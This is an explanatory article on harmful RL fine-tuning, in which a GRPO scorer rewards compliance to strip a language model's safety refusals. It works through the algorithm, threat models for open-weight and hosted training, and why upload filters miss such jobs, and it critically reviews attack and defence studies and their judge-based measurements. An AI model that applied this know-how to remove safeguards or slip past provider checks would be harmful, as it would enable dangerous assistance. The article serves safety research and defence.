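# Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of reasoning models

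## What is harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, or harmful RL, is a way of removing a language model's safety training. Someone takes a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, gives it such requests, and uses a program to score its responses and reward those that comply. Over many rounds the model moves from refusing to complying, and the person running the training never has to supply a harmful answer.

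Harmful supervised fine-tuning (harmful SFT), an older and better-studied attack with the same aim, trains a model to imitate answers that comply with harmful requests. Both attacks depend on the same fact about how developers make models safe.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The resulting model writes fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, shows how two models continue an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, gives the name and then continues with governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the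 later stages, gives the president's name and dates in office, then stops.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to change how it behaves. Lambert divides the methods developers use after pre-training into three types. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores answers with a check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

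Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes developers doing this with SFT or RLHF, the same methods that shape tone and format. Refusal behavior is therefore stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and more training can change it. Huang and colleagues think this behavior is shallow, calling it "a delicate veil" over what the model absorbed in pre-training. The ease with which attackers undo safety training gives this view some support.

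A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example. Attackers value these models for their ability to reason. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOKEN BUNCHER*, which proposes a defence, that a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is not much of a threat, because complex harmful tasks require competence. This is why it matters whether one kind of attack damages that competence less than the other.

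### What each attack needs

A language model can be treated as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ means the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Harmful supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed list of harmful requests $x$, each paired with a harmful answer $y$, and adjusts $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. The attacker must first obtain the answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who compared the two attacks in *HarmRLVR*, consider this a real drawback of harmful SFT.

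Harmful RL needs requests and a scorer. Training tries to make the average score as large as possible, and that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability of drawing request $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward function gives to response $y$. The average weights each response by the current model's probability of writing it, so it rises when the parameters shift probability towards responses that score well. Nothing in the formula restricts what $r$ may reward. Cao (2025) builds on this in *Fight Fire with Fire*, another defence paper, observing that every reinforcement-learning method for language models maximises an objective of this form. The procedure that teaches a model to solve equations, or to refuse harmful requests, can therefore also teach it to comply with harmful requests.

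The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which is not about attacks, compares SFT and reinforcement learning in a common framework. Both change the probability of the tokens in a response, and a coefficient scales the change. In SFT, the response comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, so every example has equal weight. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the response and the coefficient depends on its score. Unlike SFT alone, reinforcement learning can therefore use a negative coefficient, which makes the response the model has just written less likely.

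On-policy training, strictly defined, is training on responses produced by the current version of the model. Lambert notes that parts of the literature have loosened the term to include text from a slightly earlier version. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment in which a model of 1.3 billion parameters learned mathematics from its own correct solutions, generated either by the starting model or by the model as it changed during training. The two runs scored about the same early on, while the two versions of the model were still nearly identical, but the on-policy run later pulled clearly ahead. The source of the text can therefore affect the result even when the questions stay the same. The experiment covered only mathematics in one small model, and it does not show that on-policy attacks do more harm.

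Training without example answers still requires some judgement about harmful answers, because the scorer has to tell compliance from refusal. It also depends on the model's own responses. An example answer can show a model something it would never have written, whereas a reward can only select among responses the model writes. If a model refused in the same words every time, there would be no better response to reward.

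According to Liu and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues were the first to explore harmful reinforcement learning (RL), in their 2024 work on unsafe feedback. Versions built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning, followed from May 2025, when Cao used one to test a defence. Liu and colleagues describe their own October 2025 study as the first systematic one for verifiable rewards, arguing that Cao had covered only two domains of harm. Developers can also use the method to test their own models. Feng and colleagues point out that OpenAI applied RL to its gpt-oss models to find out how harmful they could become.

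### One round of GRPO

The algorithm is the same whatever the scorer rewards, so mathematics serves as well as anything to explain it. One round has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model receives a prompt and writes several responses to it. Each response is a rollout. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. **Score.** The scorer gives every rollout a number, $r_i$ for rollout $i$. For a maths problem this might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
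3. **Compare.** The algorithm works out how each score stands against the others in the group.
4. **Update.** Training makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. The changed model then goes on to the next prompts.

The third step yields the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than the baseline it is compared with. In GRPO the baseline is the group's own average:

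$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four rollouts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each failed rollout therefore has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, and the successful one has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73. The successful rollout gets a strong upward push, equal in size to the three downward pushes combined.

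Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of rollouts, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.433 and advantages of −0.5 and 1.5, but doesn't change the direction of each push. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

If all four rollouts score 0, the mean is also 0, and so is every advantage. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The advantages are also 0 if all four rollouts score 1. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group, so a group with identical scores gives no training signal, however good or bad the rollouts are. Several defences against harmful RL try to make the scores within a group identical.

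The comparison also discards the scale of the score differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce practically the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a defect and write that the advantage explodes when the scores nearly coincide. "Explodes" is too strong for this formula, since no advantage can exceed 1.73 with four rollouts and the first of the two conventions. But their concern is sound, because noise of 0.01 in the scorer can affect an update as strongly as a real success.

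GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, without estimating which sentences contributed to the score. A score for the final answer alone therefore still changes the chain of thought that led a reasoning model to that answer. GRPO also uses clipping, a limit on updates taken from an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once the ratio passes a set margin in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to updates from that batch. Clipping is rarely active in ordinary preference training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found PPO's version active less than 5% of the time on average, and took this as a sign that the model changes slowly from one round to the next.

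A response that scores high in one round is slightly more likely to appear in the next round's group, where it can score high again. Cao calls this process self-reinforcing and says this feedback is what makes harmful RL dangerous.

### The tie to a reference copy

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that, without a restraint, a model trained to maximize a score can drift towards text that the scorer rates highly although it is poor or even gibberish. The standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model usually taken just before reinforcement learning began.

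The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution $P$ and a reference $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model refuses some request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the new model does each 50% of the time. The KL divergence of the new model from the reference is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so a reported KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model came first.

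GRPO multiplies the KL divergence from the reference model by a chosen weight and subtracts it from the objective, so each update balances a higher score against distance from the reference. This penalty keeps the text coherent and the model near its starting point, whatever that was, but it does not measure whether outputs are harmful. Researchers also use KL divergence only to measure how far a finished round of training has moved a model, and on which kinds of prompt.

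### Other baselines

GRPO is one of several related algorithms used in studies of harmful RL. The algorithms differ mainly in what they compare a response's score with.

PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and updates that prediction at every token. A response counts as good if it earns more reward than predicted. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO was developed largely to avoid this memory use.

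REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also drops the critic. It subtracts the average score of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's score and does not divide by the standard deviation. With scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful rollout has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each failure has a baseline of one third and an advantage of about −0.33. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer this baseline because it excludes the rollout's own score, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

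REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch of prompts, often a thousand responses or more, so it can work with a single rollout per prompt. Hu and colleagues proposed it to address the instability of small groups. A second version subtracts the group's mean before normalising over the batch.

In ordinary training, these choices affect cost and stability, and researchers debate them at length. For harmful RL, what the algorithms have in common matters more. Feng and colleagues observe that in all of them the advantage guides the model towards the rollouts that scored higher. A defence that stops only GRPO would therefore be of limited use.

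### Response entropy

Rollouts can differ only if the model is in some doubt about what to write. Entropy measures that doubt. At a single step, with context $c$ (the prompt and the response so far), the entropy of the next token is

$$H(Y \mid c) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid c)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it falls to 0.06. A model certain of its next token has an entropy of 0. Response entropy is the average over the $T$ steps of a response $y$ to a request $q$:

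$$\bar H(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$. This definition comes from Feng and colleagues, who distinguish entropy from perplexity, a more familiar quantity that reflects how probable the chosen tokens were. Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model might have chosen.

As a simplified case, suppose that a scorer gives 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, and that a well-aligned model complies with some request once in a hundred tries. The chance that the model refuses in all four rollouts of a group is 0.99 to the fourth power, or 96%. In those groups every advantage is zero, so GRPO gets no learning signal. If the model complies a quarter of the time, all four rollouts get the same score in only 32% of groups, and if it complies half the time, this falls to 12.5%. The signal is therefore scarce at first,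 plentiful when the model complies about half the time, and scarce again once it nearly always complies.

Low entropy makes uniform groups more likely, but a model can have low average entropy and still be uncertain at the single token that decides between "I can't" and "Sure". It can also have high entropy and refuse every time, in many different phrasings. The attack depends on variation in the scores, and entropy is a convenient proxy for this because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it without a scorer.

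### Who controls the training

The attacker's access to the model determines what a defender can do. Anyone can download and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model. An attacker who does this uses their own machines, data, scorer and algorithm, and nobody else inspects the training. The developer can therefore intervene only before release, and any protection has to be built into the weights.

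In a hosted training service, the provider keeps the model's parameters. Under the usual assumptions, as Huang and colleagues describe them, the customer uploads data but has no control over training, while the provider controls the algorithm, may filter the data, and runs the finished model on its own computers. They wrote mainly about supervised attacks, but they note that OpenAI opened a reinforcement fine-tuning service in December 2024, and Feng and colleagues list similar services from Amazon and Thinking Machines. These services may let customers choose more of the training configuration than Huang and colleagues assume. Filtering also changes, because a harmful RL job contains only requests and a scorer, with no harmful answers for a filter to catch.

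Customers can break a hosted model's safety training by accident. Huang and colleagues think customers more often upload harmful examples unknowingly than on purpose, and they cite findings that even harmless data can weaken refusals. Accidents seem less likely with harmful RL, because someone has to collect harmful requests and reward the model for complying with them, although a carelessly designed scorer that rewards helpfulness above all else might have nearly the same effect.

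Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the resources to fine-tune a finished model but not to take a raw pre-trained one through all the later training stages, which would require far more computing power and harmful data. This limits what their results can mean, because an attacker with those resources could start from a model that never learned to refuse, and no defence of the finished model would stop them. A defender's realistic aim is to make fine-tuning the finished model harder.

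## How much safety is lost, and how little data does it take?

Experiments on open-weight models of up to about 20 billion parameters consistently show that harmful RL can remove most of a model's refusals, and that a handful of harmful requests, sometimes only one, can be enough. How much harmful help the retrained models can give is less certain, because the studies rely on automated judges whose ratings often differ.

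### Three small models

Cao ran the attack, mainly to test a defence against it, on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests covered two domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and a separate model rated each response on a ten-point scale for how harmful and detailed it was. Cao's headline result is that scores rose from between 0 and 2 to between 7 and 9 within 50 training steps, using only one to five prompts. (A step is one update of the model's parameters.) The step-by-step results, from tests with 20 requests per domain, vary more than that:

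| Training steps | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

The headline result holds for two of the three models. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, had reached only 2.5 by step 50 and needed between 100 and 200 steps to pass 7. All three models reached similar final scores, but at quite different speeds.

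Cao also describes tipping points beyond which safety collapses quickly. LLaMA3-8B fits that description, jumping from 1.0 to 8.9 in 30 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B climbed steadily. One would expect a sudden jump from GRPO, because it gets little training signal while the model nearly always refuses. Cao's sample responses to one cybercrime request show how the change can begin. At step 1, the model refuses outright. At step 10, it still declines but adds some legitimate advice, and this slightly less complete refusal already scores higher. By step 20, it offers instructions.

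The main weakness of the experiment is that the harm score was also the reward. Training pushed the model towards whatever that scorer rated highly, so a high final score shows only that training increased the reward. Showing that the responses became more harmful by any other measure requires a second, independent judge.

### Fifteen models and a single prompt

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) was a much broader test. It applied GRPO to 15 models from six families, including reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters each. Harm was measured on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of harmful requests. Three automated judges graded the responses, with one judge covering three of the benchmarks. None of the judges was the scorer used in training. Six more benchmarks measured utility, or ordinary ability: general knowledge, common sense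 (two tests), school mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions.

One version of the attack used a full set of harmful requests for training, and the other used a single request. Microsoft (2026), in its own summary of the work, calls that request relatively mild. It is for disinformation and mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

The study's overall score multiplies the attack success rate by the share of utility that the model retains. A model that complies with 90% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its utility would score 81%. Multiplying the two prevents an attack from scoring well if it leaves the model answering everything with nonsense. On average, the full version scored 81% and the single-prompt version 79%.

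For comparison, Russinovich and colleagues tested two methods that edit a model directly instead of training it on a reward. Abliteration, which suppresses an internal direction associated with refusal, scored 69%. TwinBreak, which uses pairs of similar prompts to find what to change, scored 58%, although they ran it on only ten of the 15 models. They did not include a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, so the results cannot show whether harmful RL removes more safety than harmful SFT would from the same models.

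Much of harmful RL's lead over abliteration also comes from a few bad comparisons. Russinovich and colleagues downloaded abliterated models that other people had published, and some of the Ministral ones were badly damaged. One had fallen from 85% to under 2% on school mathematics. Another, judging by its name, was made from an older Ministral release than the model it represents in the comparison. Recalculating the overall score from the published benchmark results without the four Ministral models cuts the lead from more than ten points to about four. Harmful RL still scores higher, but its main advantage in this study is that it worked on every model.

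Some of the models were also less safe to begin with. The three distilled DeepSeek models, small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, had attack success rates between 29% and 78% before the attack. The overall score uses only the final success rate, so it includes compliance that existed before the attack. On the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average success across the five benchmarks rose from 59% to about 80%, so the attack added only about 21 percentage points.

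Some models also lost utility, although the averages held up well. Training on a single prompt cut the instruction-following score of the distilled Llama model from 59% to 25% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 73% to 53%. It also cut Qwen3-14B's score on school mathematics from 92% to 71%. These models lost much less, or nothing, on the same tests when trained on the full set of requests.

### How one request can affect many kinds of harm

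A single prompt can supply many training examples, because the model answers it again in every round and gets feedback each time. This explains how training on one request can change the model's response to that request, but not why the change should spread to others.

The spread is clearest in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Sorry-Bench, one of the five harm benchmarks, sorts its requests into narrow categories, from insults to terrorism. Before the attack, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of the requests overall, including most of those for medical advice and none of those about malware. After training on the one disinformation request, it complied with 93% overall and at least 60% in every category. Each category has only about ten requests, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is too broad to be due to chance. Russinovich and colleagues also found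 signs inside another model, Gemma2-9B, that its general notion of harmfulness had shifted.

Image generators seem to behave differently. When Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion only on sexual requests, the rate of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the rates for violent and disturbing images rose less, and less consistently.

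The choice of benchmark changes the result for GPT-OSS-20B considerably. These are the attack success rates that Russinovich and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before | Full set of requests | One request | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13 | 91 | 93 | 70 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 86 | 94 | 98 |
| HarmBench | 0 | 87 | 96 | 98 |
| JailbreakBench | 0 | 77 | 91 | 96 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 61 | 46 | 18 |

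After the same single-prompt training, the model scores 93% on Sorry-Bench and 46% on StrongREJECT. This is partly because StrongREJECT gives partial credit, scoring each response from 0 to 1, so 46% could mean that the model complied fully with about half the requests or halfway with nearly all of them. Abliteration scores higher than single-prompt training on three of the five benchmarks and much lower on the other two.

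### A second group and a hosted service

Another group has since attacked the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, through a commercial training service run by Thinking Machines. *Bait*, a defence paper (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), reports average harm scores from an automated judge before and after harmful RL. The model's score rose from 0.2 to 68 on the AdvBench benchmark, from 0.3 to 79 on HarmBench and from 5 to 53 on BeaverTails. These figures are not directly comparable with Microsoft's because the judge and the training differed, but they confirm that the attack works when a provider controls the training algorithm and the customer supplies only the requests and the scores.

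The effect was much weaker in some of Huang and colleagues' other experiments, which mixed a minority of harmful requests into training on an ordinary task. Qwen3-VL-8B ended with a harm score of 11, compared with 14 for a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family and 37 for one with 2 billion. They take this as a sign that larger models resist harmful training better. But GPT-OSS-20B is larger than all three and lost far more safety, so size alone is not much protection. The share of harmful requests probably matters too, since harm scores rose with it in their experiments. As in Cao's experiment, the judge that measured harm in these mixed runs also supplied the reward.

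### What a judge's score measures

Researchers cannot read tens of thousands of responses, so they use a language model or a trained classifier to grade them. The grade usually reflects whether the tested model complied with the request, and sometimes also how specific the response was. The grader does not try out the instructions in a response or check them against expert knowledge. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence that a model has become willing to help, but not that its help is correct or usable.

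After 185 steps of the attack, an undefended model responds to a request about making a toxic gas with a string of phrases about unstable and volatile structures, repeating the word "highly" over and over. The response contains nothing anyone could follow, yet Cao cites it as a case of increasingly detailed and technical harmful content.

One of the damaged Ministral models in the Microsoft results performs at the level of guessing on a multiple-choice knowledge test and gets under 2% of school mathematics problems right. Its attack success rate is still 90% on AdvBench and HarmBench and 85% on JailbreakBench, but it is 0% on Sorry-Bench and 1% on StrongREJECT. The three benchmarks with high rates all use the same judge, LlamaGuard-3-8B, and the other two use different ones. Two more damaged models in the study show the same split. The most likely explanation is that LlamaGuard reacts to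 the harmful request, or to the absence of a clear refusal, and marks a garbled response as unsafe.

These are also the three benchmarks on which abliteration beat single-prompt training on GPT-OSS-20B, so that advantage is hard to interpret. But the finding that harmful RL removes refusals does not depend on LlamaGuard. Across the 15 models, the full version of the attack scored 86% to 98% on Sorry-Bench and 42% to 76% on StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT range is probably the more cautious guide to how much substance the responses contained.

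Other work on measurement suggests that these problems are widespread. *JailMeter* (2026) describes the criteria for a successful attack as highly inconsistent across studies. Some researchers search for refusal phrases, while others grade toxicity or harmfulness. Studies that use the same label can also set different thresholds. Liu and colleagues, for example, count only responses with the highest possible harm score, which is stricter than a yes-or-no judgment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) questions whether new attacks succeed more often or are just better at exploiting judges, and cites evidence that judges can be swayed by style and by text that merely sounds harmful. This doubt applies especially to harmful RL, because it trains a model to score highly with a judge. Using a different judge for the final test helps, but both judges may make the same mistakes.

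With these reservations, Microsoft's reading of its results seems about right. The company says current safety training meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments, but can be more fragile than developers assume once someone trains the model further.

### Why a filter for harmful answers finds nothing

A hosted fine-tuning provider that scans uploads has a fair chance of catching harmful SFT, because many of the example answers are recognisably harmful and a classifier can reject them before training starts.

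A harmful RL upload has no answers to scan because the model writes them later, during training on the provider's computers. A filter could look for harmful requests instead, but these are weak evidence of what the customer intends, since a developer who wants to strengthen refusals also needs harmful requests and might use the same ones. The two cases differ in which responses the scorer rewards. In the hosted service that Huang and colleagues studied, the scorer runs on the customer's side, so the provider receives only the scores.

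Filtering is even harder because the attack needs so little data. A filter that misses a few harmful examples among thousands may remove enough of the others to weaken a supervised attack. But if one mild request is enough, the filter has to catch that request, and a threshold strict enough to do so would also block many legitimate customers, such as those training a model to recognise disinformation.

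## Does it keep reasoning ability better than supervised attacks do?

Two studies ran harmful RL and harmful SFT on the same models. In both, harmful RL removed more refusals and, on average, damaged ordinary ability less. The size of the difference depends on the model, the test and how the researchers ran the harmful SFT. The only comparison that includes reasoning models found no difference between the two attacks in how much accuracy those models kept.

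### Three models and equal computing time

In the *TokenBuncher* paper, Feng and colleagues compared harmful SFT with harmful RL on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B before proposing their defence. They ran both attacks on the same two processors for similar times, 30 to 55 minutes for SFT and 40 to 55 minutes for RL. Because SFT is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, they ran it at low, middle and high rates.

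Three tests measured ordinary ability: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder, competition-style problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects). A fourth test, WMDP-evil, consists of expert questions asked on behalf of someone with a stated harmful purpose. Attack success is the share of responses to StrongREJECT requests that the BeaverDam-7B classifier labelled unsafe. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

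| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| Harmful SFT, low rate | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| Harmful SFT, middle rate | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Harmful SFT, high rate | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Harmful RL | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

Of the 500 GSM8K questions, this model answered one fewer correctly after harmful RL and 281 fewer after SFT at the middle learning rate. SFT at the low rate barely reduced accuracy but left most of the refusals in place. On all three models, harmful RL had a higher attack success rate than SFT at any of the three learning rates.

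Feng and colleagues judged responses more carefully than some of the earlier experiments did. They used two judges, neither of which had supplied the reward, and checked one of them, BeaverDam, against 480 responses that people had labelled. BeaverDam agreed with the human labels more closely than LlamaGuard-3, which marked many safe responses as harmful. This fits the suspicion that LlamaGuard inflated some of Microsoft's results. The second judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave no credit for incoherent text. It rated Qwen2.5-7B's StrongREJECT responses 9.1 out of 10 after harmful RL and 7.8 after the most harmful version of SFT.

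Feng and colleagues conclude that harmful SFT faces a strict trade-off between ability and attack success. Ministral-8B does not fit this well, because low-rate SFT removed much of its safety training with little loss in mathematics. Attack success rose from 20% to 69%, while GSM8K accuracy went from 73.0% to 74.2% and MATH accuracy from 52.0% to 49.2%. The model also lost four points on MMLU-Pro. Harmful RL did better still, with 84% attack success, no loss on either mathematics test and about one point lost on MMLU-Pro.

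The headline result, that harmful RL causes a 25.2% smaller drop in ordinary performance, also depends on the choice of learning rate. Comparing harmful RL with middle-rate SFT in the published scores reproduces that number. Averaged over the three models and three ordinary tests, scores fell by 25.5% of their original value after middle-rate SFT, 3.9% after low-rate SFT, and 0.4% after harmful RL. Low-rate SFT is not a fair comparison either, because it removed far less safety from the two Qwen models. A fair test would compare ability after attacks that produced equal harm, but three learning rates are too few for that.

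### Losing easy problems and keeping hard ones

After middle-rate SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of the MATH problems but only 33% of the much easier GSM8K problems. A model that can still do most competition problems has probably not lost the ability to do school arithmetic. More likely, training changed how the model answers. For example, it may have stopped writing out its working on problems that look simple, or begun giving its final answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. The high-rate results make a simple loss of ability even less plausible, because GSM8K was 16 points higher than at the middle rate while MATH was eight points lower.

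The same thing happened in the other comparison, by Liu and colleagues. After harmful SFT, Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 81.3% to 51.6%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, it fell from 29.4% to 28.4%, a difference of five questions. Liu and colleagues write that harmful SFT significantly degrades reasoning, but only the GSM8K result supports this claim.

SFT did some real damage to reasoning. Middle-rate SFT also took about nine points off Qwen2.5-7B's MATH score and eight off its MMLU-Pro score, and high-rate SFT halved Ministral-8B's MATH score. But the 56-point fall on GSM8K probably overstates how much reasoning ability the model lost. A change in answering habits would also make a model less useful.

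### Expert questions with a harmful purpose

Ordinary math problems only indirectly measure whether a model could help with a difficult harmful task. Feng and colleagues built WMDP-evil to measure this more directly. They started from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could be used to cause harm. Many of its questions are harmless as written, and someone might ask them for a course or defensive work.

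Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question so that the person asking states a malicious purpose but the correct answer stays the same. In one example, a question about the best encryption for an office wireless network becomes a question from someone breaking into an embassy's network. They kept only the rewritten questions that an automated moderation service flagged.

Each WMDP-evil question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The three models scored between 14.6% and 16.5% before any attack, presumably because they refused most questions. The score therefore depends on both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right.

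Feng and colleagues conclude that harmful RL makes models answer correctly much more often than harmful SFT does, but the total scores alone cannot establish this. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of the questions they answer. If one answers 82% of the questions and the other answers 65%, they will score about 66% and 52%. Qwen2.5-7B actually scored 65.3% after harmful RL and 52.1% after middle-rate SFT. A difference in willingness to answer could therefore produce the whole gap, with no difference in knowledge or reasoning.

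After high-rate SFT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.8% on WMDP-evil, worse than guessing and worse than before the attack, although it complied with 68% of the StrongREJECT requests. It must often have failed to choose an option, or chosen one in a form the scorer missed. Here too, the score seems to reflect a change in the form of the answers.

The reported 50.1% advantage on WMDP-evil is again relative to middle-rate SFT. It is the average of improvements of 18% on Qwen2.5-3B, 25% on Qwen2.5-7B and 107% on Ministral-8B, so most of it comes from Ministral-8B. The average falls to 37% when harmful RL is compared with the best supervised score for each model. Harmful RL still scores higher on every model, by 8 to 20 percentage points.

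### Five models and 64 requests

Liu and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both attacks used the same 64 harmful requests. An uncensored model wrote the answers used for harmful supervised fine-tuning.

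The table gives average attack success over the HEx-PHI and AdvBench benchmarks. Accuracy is the average over three 500-question tests: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news stories by topic, and solving GSM8K maths problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, RL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
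| Llama-3-8B | 84.3 | 96.9 | 78.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 | 94.8 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.5 | 96.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.7 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 85.0 | 96.0 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 83.3 |

On average, accuracy rose by 1.3 points after harmful RL and fell by 3.5 points after harmful SFT. The drop after SFT comes entirely from the two older Llama models, which lost 12 and 14 points. Llama-3.1-8B also lost almost six points after harmful RL, so harmful RL does not always preserve reasoning ability. The other three models lost practically no accuracy under either attack.

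Those three include both reasoning models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed. The DeepSeek model gained more than eight points from each attack, probably because it presented its answers differently, since neither attack taught it mathematics or text classification. Two of the three tests only involve sorting short texts into categories, which is a weak check on reasoning. Liu and colleagues give separate mathematics scores for Llama-3-8B, but it is not a reasoning model. Their results therefore provide no evidence that harmful RL preserves a reasoning model's abilities better than harmful SFT does.

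Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the models' answers to ordinary open-ended questions on a ten-point scale. The average was 7.7 both before the attacks and after each one. On three of the five models, the supervised version scored slightly higher than the RL version. Harmful SFT did not make the two Llama models noticeably worse at conversation, whatever its effect on their accuracy.

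The difference in safety is more consistent, since harmful RL had the higher attack success rate on every model. But the difference depends partly on the study's strict threshold, which counts an attack as successful only if the answer gets the top harm score. The average harm scores are much closer, at 4.94 out of 5 for RL and 4.81 for SFT. Liu and colleagues observed that supervised models often attached warnings or disclaimers to harmful answers, which may have kept many of those answers from getting the top score. RL also had an advantage because, unlike SFT, it was trained with the same scoring guide that the final judge used, although the training scorer and the judge were different models.

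### Learning rates, data and stopping points

Part of harmful RL's apparent advantage may come from its lower learning rate, since larger updates tend to disturb more of what a model has learned. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, harmful RL ran at the same learning rate as the gentlest version of SFT, while the most damaging versions of SFT ran at much higher rates. Liu and colleagues also gave SFT a much higher rate than RL.

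Harmful RL can destroy reasoning ability if the updates are too large. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with RL at two higher learning rates. At the lower of the two, attack success was 97%, but accuracy fell from 78% to 55%. At the higher one, which they also used for SFT, accuracy and attack success both ended at zero.

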